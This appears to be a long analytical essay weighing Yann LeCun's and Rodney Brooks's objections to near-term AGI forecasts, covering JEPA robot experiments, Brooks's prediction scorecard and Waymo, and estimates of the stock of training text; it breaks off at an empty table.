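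The reported figures are inconsistent. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, which at 20 megabytes a second comes to more than 1,000 trillion bytes. Either the reported rate is ten times too high or the reported total is ten times too low. If the total is wrong, the child has seen ten times as much data as LeCun claimed, and text supplies even less by comparison.

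The bigger problem is that bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, whereas text is a condensed record of what people thought worth writing down. Children who are born blind receive none of this visual data, yet they grow up as intelligent as anyone else and know that a dropped cup falls. They can still use their bodies to push things and find out what happens, which a network training on text cannot do. The comparison with children is therefore a better argument for learning by acting than for learning from large amounts of video, as LeCun's systems mostly do.

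One of LeCun's own predictions counts against this premise. In 2022 he said that if someone pushes a table, an object on it obviously moves too. He believed that no text in the world explains this, so a machine trained on text would never learn it. Even a "GPT-5000", he said, was "never gonna learn about this". GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, correctly answered a question about this example.

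GPT-4 was an imperfect test because it could also process images and OpenAI had trained it further with human ratings, but those additions are unlikely to have taught it about tables. More likely, people have written so much about furniture, trays, trucks and spilled drinks that a network can work out the rule without anyone stating it. Hassabis drew a similar lesson at Stanford about how much information language contains.

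LeCun gives an answer in later talks, though he does not discuss the table in particular. He grants that LLMs have superhuman knowledge in text form. In his view, a correct sentence about a table is one more piece of that knowledge, and people overrate it because the language is fluent. He now prefers a physical test of whether a robot can clear the dinner table or load the dishwasher. This is a reasonable test of intelligence in general, but in 2022 he was asking whether a machine trained on text could learn the fact about the table at all. A robot can also fail at the dishwasher because it has clumsy hands or because robot data is scarce, even if the model controlling it has learned where plates go. The strong premise that text cannot teach basic physics has failed, but the weaker one, that text is a poor way to learn how to handle things, has not been refuted.

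Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero, a professor at Brown, published a study on 29 October 2026. They say it shows that a small model well supplied with data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times larger. This claim about efficiency is plausible, but it is less damaging to the LLM approach than the ratio suggests. An LLM 660 times the size of a small model may still be far smaller than the largest LLMs, and a better internal picture matters for AGI only if the system can do more with it.

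### Whether errors pile up

LeCun also argues that LLMs become less reliable as their answers get longer, because they produce one token at a time and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If every token has a small probability *e* of introducing an error that the answer cannot recover from, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still good is (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 37 percent chance of still being good, and an answer of 10,000 tokens has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance.

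The formula is correct, but it assumes that the error rate stays constant and that mistakes can't be repaired. Neither assumption holds for current systems. Models trained to reason often detect a wrong step and go back. An agent can run a program it has written and fix it if it crashes, so the mistake delays the result but does not ruin it. The coding agents that impressed Hassabis in 2026 can write far more than 10,000 tokens on a single job, which they would almost never finish if LeCun's assumptions applied to them. His argument still has some force where nothing checks the work along the way, as in a long legal analysis with no test to run.

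Error accumulation also affects LeCun's own approach. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) describes a video model that LeCun helped to build at Meta, and lists error accumulation among the model's limitations. When the model predicts several steps ahead, it feeds each prediction back in as input, and its accuracy drops with every step. The problem comes from predicting in many small steps, whether words or moments of video, so it is not a reason to give up on LLMs in particular.

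### Planning and prediction

LeCun's deepest objection is that LLMs cannot plan. He said at Davos in 2026 that people plan by predicting the consequences of their actions, and that he could not imagine anyone building agentic systems that lack this ability. He argues that a system needs a world model to do this, and he does not believe LLMs have one.

The general principle is hard to dispute, but agents built on LLMs were already doing useful work when he said this, so either they can predict consequences to some extent or an agent can get by without much prediction. Both are probably true of programming. To write code that works, a model has to anticipate what each line will do, but it can also run the code and try again if it guessed wrong. Trial and error is a good substitute for foresight when mistakes are easy to fix, but not when a robot is carrying a glass, so LeCun's argument is much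 more convincing about robots than about software.

He also argues on technical grounds that the LLM method will not extend to the physical world. A network can assign a probability to every possible next token because a vocabulary is finite, but no one can list every possible next second of video. The future is "basically an infinite list of possibilities", he said in the debate, and twenty years of attempts to predict video pixel by pixel have failed to produce an understanding of physics. He was still calling pixel prediction a false problem in September 2026, when he gave a computer vision conference lecture that the Chinese technology site Leiphone published as *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026).

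Modern video generators, however, do not need to list every possible future. They produce one plausible continuation at a time and can be run again to produce another. Hassabis thinks such generators may contain the beginnings of a world model. His disagreement with LeCun on this point is much sharper than the one the press reported in May. LeCun's best reply is that generating every pixel wastes computation on details that do not matter to a plan, and he can cite experiments to support it.

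### How JEPA works

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he proposed in 2022. An embedding, or encoding, is a list of numbers with which a network represents its input. A JEPA predicts the encoding of whatever it cannot see, and never tries to reproduce the thing itself. In V-JEPA 2, training goes like this:

1. Software cuts a video clip into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 pixels square, and hides some of them. Call the visible part *x* and the hidden part *y*.
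2. A network called the encoder turns *x* into an encoding.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives this encoding together with markers for the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the encoding of *y*.
4. Another copy of the encoder, which sees the whole clip, computes the actual encoding of *y*.
5. The training algorithm measures the distance between the two encodings by adding up the differences between their numbers, and adjusts the encoder and the predictor to make it smaller.

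In symbols, training minimises ‖*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *E*′(*y*)‖, where *E* is the encoder, *P* the predictor and *E*′ the second copy of the encoder.

A video generator that continues a scene in a park has to place every leaf, even though nobody could know where the wind will move it, while a JEPA can leave the leaves out. Its encoder and predictor are trained together, and both do better when the encoding contains only what the predictor can predict. The encoder therefore tends to keep the path of a thrown ball and drop the exact position of each blade of grass. Engineers deliberately leave out detail in a similar way. In a discussion in the journal Daedalus, LeCun and Manyika (2026) give the example of airflow, where it is sometimes enough to predict lift and drag without simulating the fluid in detail.

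This approach fails if the encoder produces the same numbers for every input. The predictor would then always be right and the distance would be zero, but the network would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, which *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, describes as all representations converging to a constant vector.

V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by setting the weights of the second copy of the encoder to a running average of the first encoder's recent weights. The training algorithm never adjusts the second copy directly, so it cannot reduce the distance simply by moving the target towards the prediction. Newer JEPAs add a penalty instead. One such penalty, SIGReg, grows as the encodings of many different inputs, taken together, depart from a cloud with equal spread in all directions. It is large if the encodings are identical, because they then form a single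 point.

To control a robot, the system also has to predict the effects of actions. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the trained encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of its movements. An operator gives the system a picture of the goal. The system encodes this picture and the current camera image, uses the predictor to test many possible movements, and picks the ones whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The arm makes the first movement, the camera takes another picture, and the process repeats. Nobody has to program the task or reward the robot for success.

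The networks in these systems are themselves transformers. LeCun objects to training a network to predict tokens or pixels, not to the transformer design that Padmanabhuni criticizes.

### What JEPA systems have done

Researchers first trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. They then compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating recorded robot movements, on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in V-JEPA 2's robot data. They made ten attempts at each task in each laboratory.

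| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a given position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

In one of the laboratories, the researchers also compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a video generator, a test that bears directly on LeCun's dispute with Hassabis. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement and never picked up and placed either object. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, although it considered ten times as many possibilities, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80 percent of attempts and the box in 50 percent. Both systems grasped the box in 20 percent of attempts. Predicting encodings was about 150 times faster per possibility than generating video. *From Generation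 to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites a later study which found that a model's encodings are useful for choosing actions because it is trained to predict rather than to reconstruct the picture.

These results are good but have limits. The researchers moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked. For the pick-and-place tasks, they gave the system two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination, which removed most of the planning. They also adapted Cosmos for robot control themselves, apparently the first people to try, and someone with more practice might get better results with it.

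AMI Labs has since worked on the planning, using an old idea of LeCun's. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes on his framework, points out that detail that helps short-term predictions may hurt long-term ones, and proposes stacking several JEPAs so that the higher ones look further ahead. Zhang, Terver and colleagues built such a stack in *H-JEPA* (October 2026). Each level predicts twice as far ahead per step as the level below, so the higher levels need fewer steps, which leaves less room for errors to build up. The top level plans a rough route to the goal and passes down the first point on that route as a target, and the bottom level works out the actual movements.

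The clearest gain came in a simulated maze with a four-legged robot. A single-level JEPA reached the goal in 18 percent of attempts, while a three-level one reached it in 73 percent and used less computing to plan. The higher levels no longer represented the position of the robot's legs but still tracked its location, the kind of abstraction LeCun had predicted. A rival system with the same division of time but only one kind of encoding did about half as well.

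Adding levels did not always help. With a fourth level, success in the maze fell to 63 percent. In a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block, the three-level system did badly however much computing it had, probably because the recordings were so short that it could use only 58 percent of the single-level system's training examples. The higher levels discarded very little in object handling generally, where everything changes at a similar speed. Slow and fast changes are easy to separate when a robot walks through a maze, because its legs move many times faster than its position changes. Zhang and colleagues ran the planning experiments in simulation with a fixed camera. On recordings of real robots, they measured how good the plans were but did not have a robot carry them out.

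Researchers at Meta carried out RoboJEPA, a larger project from the same week, although French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) treated it as part of AMI Labs' research. Mahmoud Assran, one of its senior authors, has since joined AMI Labs. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of between 22 million and 8 billion weights on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. A curve fitted to the errors of the smaller models accurately forecast the errors of the two largest. As computing increased, abilities appeared in a regular order: moving the arm, holding an object, getting around an obstacle, and pushing an object to a target. The last of these needed about a hundred times as much computing as moving the arm. LeCun has called it a "delusion" that scaling up LLMs will lead to human-level intelligence, but JEPA models also improved with scale in this study.

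On a real arm, the largest RoboJEPA grasped an object in 67 percent of attempts and lifted it in 50 percent. The figures for π0.5, a rival that builds on a language model and takes written instructions, were 5 and 0 percent. But on the hardest of the three tasks, picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, RoboJEPA succeeded 27 percent of the time and π0.5 53 percent. Zholus and colleagues warn against a direct comparison, because the systems were trained differently and received their goals in different forms. They suspect that the word "lift" was rare in π0.5's robot data. RoboJEPA's 27 percent is also well below V-JEPA 2's result, but RoboJEPA was given only a picture of the final result and had to find the intermediate steps itself.

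The experiments support LeCun's claim that predicting encodings is a better basis for controlling robots than generating video. They provide much less evidence about LLMs. A system that picks up a cup two times out of three is far from human-level intelligence, and no JEPA has shown the kind of reasoning people use LLMs for. To make his case against LLMs, LeCun would need a JEPA system that solves some important class of unfamiliar problems on which the best LLMs keep failing even as they get larger.

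AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, reportedly the largest first funding round of any European start-up, but in early June it had only about a dozen staff and no product, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). By mid-November it had published research but had not announced a model or product of its own.

AMI Labs also sounds less hostile to LLMs than LeCun, its founder and executive chairman. FutureSearch noted that its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has called world models and LLMs "complementary, not replaceable", a view close to Hassabis's own. V-JEPA 2's developers connected their video encoder to an LLM so that it could answer questions about videos, and the combined system set records for its size on several tests.

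## Rodney Brooks's remark that AGI could be 300 years away

The 300-year figure comes from Om Malik's interview *iRobot Founder*, published by the technology newsletter Crazy Stupid Tech on 29 September 2025. Malik asked Brooks how he saw the future of AI and robots. Brooks compared AI research to alchemy, then said that AGI "could be 300 years away" because "we're dealing in the wrong kind of ...".

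Brooks's 300-year estimate is conditional, though it doesn't sound that way when read alone. In the interview, he first asks whether what happens in the brain is really computation, why people believe it is, and whether AI researchers are trying to build a rocket by writing a program. The 300 years apply only if they are. *best thing i read this week* excerpted the interview a few days later, starting halfway through those questions, so its readers missed most of the condition. Just before the alchemy passage, the transcript prints "Do you want my really crazy stuff?" as part of Malik's question, but the line makes sense only as Brooks's reply, and it is a fair description of what follows.

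Brooks has worked in AI for fifty years. He directed MIT's AI laboratory, co-founded iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and now builds robot carts for warehouses at his company Robust.AI. In a series of essays on the future of robotics and AI, he wrote that AGI is possible in principle and that he would never have started in the field if he had thought otherwise.

### Where the number comes from

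In a lecture at Oxford in November 2018, Brooks (2018) called a survey result that put AGI at 2040 very optimistic. He suggested that finding the right way to think about the problem might take 150 years, and added that nobody knows. When the writer Martin Ford asked AI researchers to predict a date for AGI, for a book published that year, Brooks said 2200. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, a blog post of May 2019, Brooks wished he had said 2300, the year he was by then using in his talks.

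He has shown no calculation for any of these. *AI has been delayed*, a short notice of the post on another site, nevertheless reported that Brooks predicted AGI would not occur before 2300.

In his 2020 essay *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks writes that he started with his beliefs about AGI and then looked for an analogy to justify them. He also writes that his estimates are ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic expert's, which cannot be true of Ford's survey, where the average answer was already 2099. His main point is that nobody knows what the technology of human-level intelligence will look like, so nobody can estimate how hard it will be to build.

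Brooks's real position seems to be that nobody can estimate how difficult AGI is, and "300 years" is a vivid way of saying so. But this is hard to reconcile with his confidence, in the same essay, that AGI will be out of reach "for a long, long time". If nobody can estimate the difficulty, AGI could turn out to be easier than people expect as well as harder.

### The argument from alchemy

The argument he gave Malik goes roughly like this:

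1. Isaac Newton, who explained gravity and invented calculus, also spent much of his life trying to turn lead into gold. He thought it was a matter of chemistry. In fact, what makes an atom lead or gold is its nucleus, which chemical reactions do not change and which nobody then knew about.
2. So a brilliant person can work on a problem for decades and get nowhere if he is wrong about what kind of problem it is.
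3. AI researchers assume that thinking is computation.
4. They may have inherited this assumption and never tested it. AI, neuroscience and the study of artificial life all took their modern form between 1945 and 1965. Many of the same people worked in more than one of them, and all three fields adopted computation as their main metaphor.
5. If the assumption is wrong, more computing will not produce AGI, just as more chemistry would not have produced gold. The wait then depends on a discovery that nobody can schedule.

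Brooks's example of Newton is historically sound. Changing one element into another involves roughly a million times more energy per atom than a chemical reaction does, so no furnace or acid could have done it. Ernest Rutherford discovered the nucleus in 1911, about 240 years after Newton took up alchemy. That interval, which Brooks does not calculate himself, is close to the 300 years he says AGI could take.

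The comparison between alchemy and AI has an obvious weakness. The alchemists never made any gold, while AI systems already do many of the things people do with their brains, including, in 2026, new mathematics. Brooks needs a case in which the wrong method kept getting better and still could not reach the goal.

In his 2020 essay, Brooks compares today's AI to aeroplanes. Aeroplanes improved throughout the twentieth century and transformed war, trade and tourism, but none will ever fly to the Moon, because that takes a rocket, which works on different principles. Brooks thinks today's AI will change the world as much as aircraft did without reaching human-level intelligence. He adds that nobody knows how strong gravity is in this analogy, meaning how hard human-level intelligence is to reach. On a planet with the same density as Earth but twice the diameter, gravity would be twice as strong,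 and chemical rockets probably could not put people into orbit.

This analogy is much better because it allows for real progress. But Brooks still assumes what he needs to show, that reaching human intelligence is like reaching the Moon and not just a high altitude. A reader objected under the essay that there is nothing between the Earth and the Moon, whereas AI researchers can build many useful partial minds on the way to a full one. Aircraft engineers could also measure the air getting thinner as they climbed, but Brooks does not name anything comparable that AI developers could measure.

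### Whether the brain computes

Brooks made his fullest case against the computational view in *The Cul-de-Sac of the Computational Metaphor* (2019), a talk to a group of scientists that the website Edge published. He begins by calling himself a materialist, but he objects to one model of what a machine is. Alan Turing based his theory of computation on a human clerk who follows rules and writes symbols on paper, and Brooks doubts that nervous systems resemble this.

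One of his examples is the polyclad flatworm, a small sea creature with a brain of about 2,000 neurons. Around 1960, experimenters transplanted brains from one worm to another. When they put a brain in back to front, the worm walked backwards for a while and then got better at walking. Brooks sees this as adaptation at every level of the animal at once, unlike anything engineers build into a computer. In some jellyfish, another of his examples, the signal that makes them swim weakens as it travels and reaches some parts of the body later than others. The parts that receive a weaker signal react faster, so the whole body moves together. Brooks thinks the mathematics of control and resonance explains this better than information processing does.

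He also described an experiment that shows how badly the wrong model can mislead research. Researchers studied a 1970s microprocessor with the methods neuroscientists use on brains. They disabled its transistors one at a time and found 98, out of about 4,000, that stopped the game Donkey Kong but not other games. A naive reader would conclude that these transistors were specific to Donkey Kong, but no computer scientist would take that conclusion seriously.

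The philosopher David Chalmers answered that computation is "a broad church". He said it includes parallel, continuous and adaptive systems, so researchers who dislike one kind should look for another. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies children, said that people kept the computational metaphor because it predicts a four-year-old's behavior better than the alternatives do. Brooks agreed with her. When the physicist Neil Gershenfeld pressed him for a replacement, Brooks admitted that he had not offered one, then sketched an idea about small pockets of order combining into larger ones.

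Chalmers's argument is stronger. A programmer could simulate the flatworm's adaptation or the jellyfish's timing on an ordinary computer, so neither example shows that computers cannot do what nervous systems do. Ordinary computers might still, in principle, be unable to simulate a brain efficiently. Seth Lloyd, who works on quantum computing, agreed with Brooks that they cannot handle quantum information efficiently, but Brooks gives no evidence that brains pose the same problem.

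The more serious gap is between the third step and the fifth. Even if brains do not compute, a computer might still match them. A program cannot do the job of a rocket, which is to lift something heavy such as a satellite, but a proof or a translation is information, and it is equally good whether a brain or a computer produced it. Brooks himself defined AGI for Malik as a machine that does everything people do with their brains, and such a machine need not work the way a brain does.

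### What Brooks did not expect

Brooks told Malik that if someone had explained LLMs to him fifteen years earlier, he would have said, "There's no way that can work." He now regards them as an encoding of information and a way to interact with it, not a way to reach AGI. But he acknowledged that their success is strange. He had used Google to translate the question "Who is Ai Weiwei?" into Chinese, pasted the characters into ChatGPT, and got back a biography in Chinese. Brooks said the Chinese room had now "showed up", referring to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a room in which someone answers questions in Chinese purely by matching symbols, to show that this would not amount to understanding.

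This admission is important because the argument from alchemy depends on an intuition about what computation cannot do, and Brooks's intuition about language was wrong.

Brooks's claims in the Oxford lecture can be checked more exactly. He named four abilities that believers in superintelligence took for granted but that, he said, researchers had no idea how to build: real perception, real manipulation of objects, reading a book, and writing or debugging a program. He illustrated the difficulty of reading with pairs of sentences that differ by one word. In one pair, a delivery truck zoomed past a school bus because it was going so fast, or because it was going so slow, and the reader has to work out what "it" means. LLMs now answer such questions easily, and coding agents routinely write and debug programs. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) acknowledged real progress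 in coding assistants but called the field narrow.

So within eight years, a larger version of the technology he considered insufficient was enough for two of the four. Perception has also improved, but its progress is harder to measure. Manipulation has improved least. In the lecture, Brooks showed a robot gripper from 1978, with two parallel jaws, next to a very similar one that his own company was selling in 2018. In February 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that developers have long traditions of collecting speech and images but none of collecting data about touch. He therefore doubts that robots will become dexterous by watching videos of people, as Tesla and the robot maker Figure hope. The robot arms' uneven results in the JEPA experiments are consistent with his doubts. Brooks, like LeCun, is more convincing about the limits of machines' physical skills than about the limits of their thinking.

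Brooks also expects a long wait because building AGI may be beyond human ability. He compares people to orcas, which are clever enough to roll on their sides in shallow water so that seals on the rocks do not see their fins. Nobody expects orcas to build a foundry. In the Oxford lecture he made the same point with dolphins trying to build a robot dolphin.

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, often works better when engineers leave the intermediate steps to the training instead of designing them. Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist at the Edge meeting, called this a bit of a rebuke to human intuition. This approach is also a way around the limit Brooks describes, because engineers can train a network to have a skill they do not understand themselves.

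### Driverless cars as a test case

Brooks thinks driverless cars show how far a good demonstration can be from a working product. In 1987 he heard a talk about a car that drove itself on the autobahn near Munich at 90 kilometres an hour. In the 2026 scorecard he revisits twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. In 2019 Musk promised a million self-driving Teslas by the following year. Brooks correctly predicted that there would be no truly driverless Tesla taxis on 31 December 2020.

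In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks argued that AGI cannot arrive before a machine can drive as well as a person, because a machine with human-level intelligence could certainly drive a car. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to take 30 to 50 years. If those years are counted from 2019, AGI would arrive in 2049 at the earliest, and Brooks considered driving "a very low bound".

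Brooks's logic is fine, but the figure he takes from Urmson is not. In the comments, a reader collected interviews with Urmson, including one in which Urmson forecast "small-scale deployments in the next five years", followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. Brooks answered that the reader was mining words, and that Urmson meant 30 to 50 years for a car that can drive anywhere. The reader's interpretation is more natural, because Urmson seems to have been describing how long the cars would take to spread, and Brooks used his figure for how long they would take to work. The argument also assumes that nothing more general will solve driving first, but an AGI that arrived in 2030 could presumably drive that year.

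It is also not obvious that driving is easier than the other abilities AGI would need. By late 2026 AI systems could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, while driverless cars still got into trouble at roadworks. Roboticists have long known that tasks people find easy can be very hard for machines. A machine that cannot drive lacks a human ability, so driving remains a fair test of whether AGI has arrived, but progress on driverless cars is a poor guide to how soon machines will master everything else.

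### How Brooks keeps score

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review it every year until 2050. Most are of the form "no earlier than" a given year. Some also have a "by" date, and a few say "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Few forecasters expose themselves to this much checking. The predictions that matter most here are these:

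| Prediction of January 2018 | Date | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally accepted "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Brooks counts LLMs, in 2023 |
| People can buy a conversational agent with long-term context | 2025 | Brooks says he was too optimistic |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Brooks already counts it as right |
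| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Disputed, because of Waymo |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands itself or people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

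A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before the given date, so the forecaster is right even if it never happens. Brooks wrote that electric cars would reach 30 percent of US sales no earlier than 2027, and their share in 2025 was heading for less than 8.5 percent. He counts that prediction as a success, though he admits the date was probably wildly optimistic. Still, many people in 2018 thought him far too pessimistic. If they had been right, his predictions of this kind would have failed, and on the whole they have not.

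The list is less informative about LLMs. It contains nothing about programming, mathematics or expert knowledge, the areas where AI has advanced fastest. It is also generous to count the "next big thing" prediction as the one clear success. Brooks was right that it would arrive in 2023 or later and that its key paper already existed, but he predicted something beyond deep learning, and LLMs are deep learning on a larger scale. A year before he scored the prediction, he thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. He readily says he had no idea it would be LLMs.

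Waymo is the hardest case. By January 2025 Brooks conceded that its San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for no earlier than 2032, and that it had arrived eight years before that date. He does not count it, because people help the cars. His scorecard that month introduced a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what companies promised but are not. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, his July 2026 review, lists three groups of helpers: agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left, and gig workers who go out to shut a door that a passenger left open.

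Brooks has good evidence that the remote staff matter. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars can treat these as stop signs, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm, and the staff could not keep up with so many requests at once. Waiting cars blocked busy junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. Brooks has also had to walk straight at a Waymo three times to keep it from squeezing past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load hanging off the back.

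But the remote staff only answer questions and give directions, while the car steers and brakes itself. In 2018 people imagined taxis that would manage without such help, so Brooks can fairly say that this is not what the companies promised. He is less fair in applying the rule. For his prediction about 50 cities, he relaxed the definition in July 2026 to include services like Waymo's. He still expected to be right, since Waymo had reached only five cities by the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. He kept the strict definition for the 2032 prediction, which he would have lost under the relaxed one. A neutral scorer would apply one definition to both and mark the 2032 date as too pessimistic, with a note about the remote staff. Brooks says the success of the business will depend on how often humans intervene. He puts it at once every few miles, but Waymo does not publish the rate.

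Waymo's record in the rest of 2026 offers some support to both sides. On 19 May, the day Hassabis spoke of the foothills of the singularity, Waymo took its cars off freeways after several safety incidents. It later returned to them, but California barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. The November incidents were the kind of rare, messy situations that Brooks says demonstrations leave out.

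Waymo, meanwhile, was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The company's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have. Help from remote staff can hardly explain the difference, because someone in an office cannot prevent a collision that is a second away. The software drives well most of the time but still needs people for unusual situations. Brooks was right that these situations would remain a problem, but he underestimated how useful a service could become without solving them.

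Brooks's predictions about animals and children are the closest he comes to a real AGI timeline. They rule out a machine with a six-year-old's understanding before 2050, a claim that contradicts Hassabis as firmly as "300 years" does and that events could prove wrong within a few decades. But they are hard to judge, because Brooks gives no test for whether a robot has "any real idea" of its own existence, and beside the mouse prediction he noted only that he would need a whole new blog post to explain it. By an "ongoing existence" he means that no day repeats another, whereas every day is a repeat for current AI systems. This is close to the continual learning that Hassabis also calls unsolved, so the two men largely agree about the gap but disagree about how long it will take to close.

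### Four time scales

In August 2026 Brooks explained why he thinks other people's forecasts go wrong. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, separates four processes that people confuse:

- A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Neural networks took almost seventy years to get from the first model of a neuron, in 1943, to the breakthrough of deep learning in 2012. Once an idea works, there is often a gold rush, with major improvements every six months or so.
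- Hype spreads much faster. In the middle of 2025 no bus in San Francisco advertised AI agents, and a year later almost every AI advertisement on the buses did.
- Adoption at scale typically takes twenty years or more for software, and longer for hardware. Linux, a free operating system, appeared in 1991, and Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012.
- Reshaping the economy takes more than fifty years of continuous deployment, as with electricity in homes or container shipping.

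People see the six-monthly improvements of a gold rush, he argues, and assume that adoption and economic change will keep the same pace.

A reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, so that a change that took fifty years with cars might take ten with generative AI. Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake. He compared it to believing that Jesus will return in one's own lifetime, and said its only support was the reader's wish to be special.

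That reply addresses the reader's motives and leaves open whether the cycles really are shorter. Brooks's own scorecard suggests that they vary a good deal. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had launched 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times eight years later, growth of 38 percent a year that he had not foreseen. Germany fired more than 3,000 V-2 rockets in the last eight months of the Second World War in Europe, and Brooks concedes in the July review that war can sometimes speed up a technology. If urgency could speed up rockets, heavy spending might speed up AI, but only evidence about AI could show whether it has. His caution looks well founded for robots and cars, which companies have to build and maintain one by one, but less so for software that people can use on computers and phones they already own.

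Hassabis's forecast mostly concerns the first of these processes. A system with the full range of human abilities could exist in a laboratory in 2030 and still need decades to reshape the economy, so slow adoption is no argument against his date. But if continual learning needs an idea that nobody has had yet, 2030 is far too soon by Brooks's reckoning, because he allows ten to twenty years for a new idea. The idea may already be in print, though. Brooks predicted in 2018 that the next big thing would be something researchers had already published, and the transformer paper of 2017 was six years old when LLMs took off. At the same pace, an idea published in 2023 would be ready in 2029.

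## Whether training data and transformers will run out of room

Srinivas Padmanabhuni of AiEnsured gave the most technical reply to Hassabis in the May coverage. He told NDTV that the volume of original training data was "shrinking due to infusion of large generated data", and that realistic human behaviour would require "activity models" as well as transformers. NDTV described these as models that understand and predict what people do, from walking or running to more complex daily activities.

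In support, NDTV quoted Musk's old remark that AI training had basically exhausted the sum of human knowledge in 2024. Musk meant that developers had already used what people had written, while Padmanabhuni meant that machine-written text is crowding out human writing, and either claim could be true without the other.

Generated text makes human text harder to find in new collections, though developers still have copies of the web from before ChatGPT. Training on bad text can do a lot of harm. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the French AI company PleIAs and several universities, cites earlier experiments in which seven parts of junk to one part of useful text cut a model's capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20. The supply of human text is also shrinking because some website owners now block the programs that collect training data, a reason Padmanabhuni did not mention.

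### How much text there is

The standard estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (2022) by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, which the research institute Epoch AI published and revised in June 2024. They started with Google's index, which they estimated at about 250 billion web pages. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per average page and about four bytes per token, that gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their published median, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, is 510 trillion.

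Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) then kept only 10 to 40 percent of the web's text, because much of it is too poor to train on. They multiplied what was left by up to five, because a model can learn more by going through the same text several times. This gave an "effective stock" of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion.

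By this estimate, Musk was wrong about 2024. The largest datasets disclosed by then held about 15 trillion tokens, while the usable web holds somewhere between 50 and 200 trillion before any repetition. He would have been right by the 2022 version of the estimate, which counted only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and predicted that developers would use all of it by 2024. Epoch raised the figure mainly because other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can train better models than collections of books and papers.

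### How large a model the text can train

Training a model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the weights) and *D* is the number of tokens. For each token, each parameter accounts for roughly two operations when the network makes its prediction and four more when the training algorithm calculates how to adjust it. A developer with a fixed amount of computing therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Hassabis's laboratory, found that the best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter. This became known as the Chinchilla rule, after the model that demonstrated it.

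By that rule, 300 trillion tokens suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, and training it takes 6 × 15 trillion × 300 trillion, or about 2.7 × 10^28 operations. Twice as much text suits a model twice as large, so the compute grows with the square of the amount of text. The 300 trillion figure already allows for repetition, so it would be double counting to assume four useful passes over those tokens and raise the limit 16-fold, to about 4.3 × 10^29 operations.

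Epoch AI said in September 2026 that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 operations, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The table starts from Grok 4 and assumes that this growth continues.

| Effective stock of text | Best model size | Training compute | Compared with Grok 4 | When the trend gets there |
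|---|---|---|---|---|
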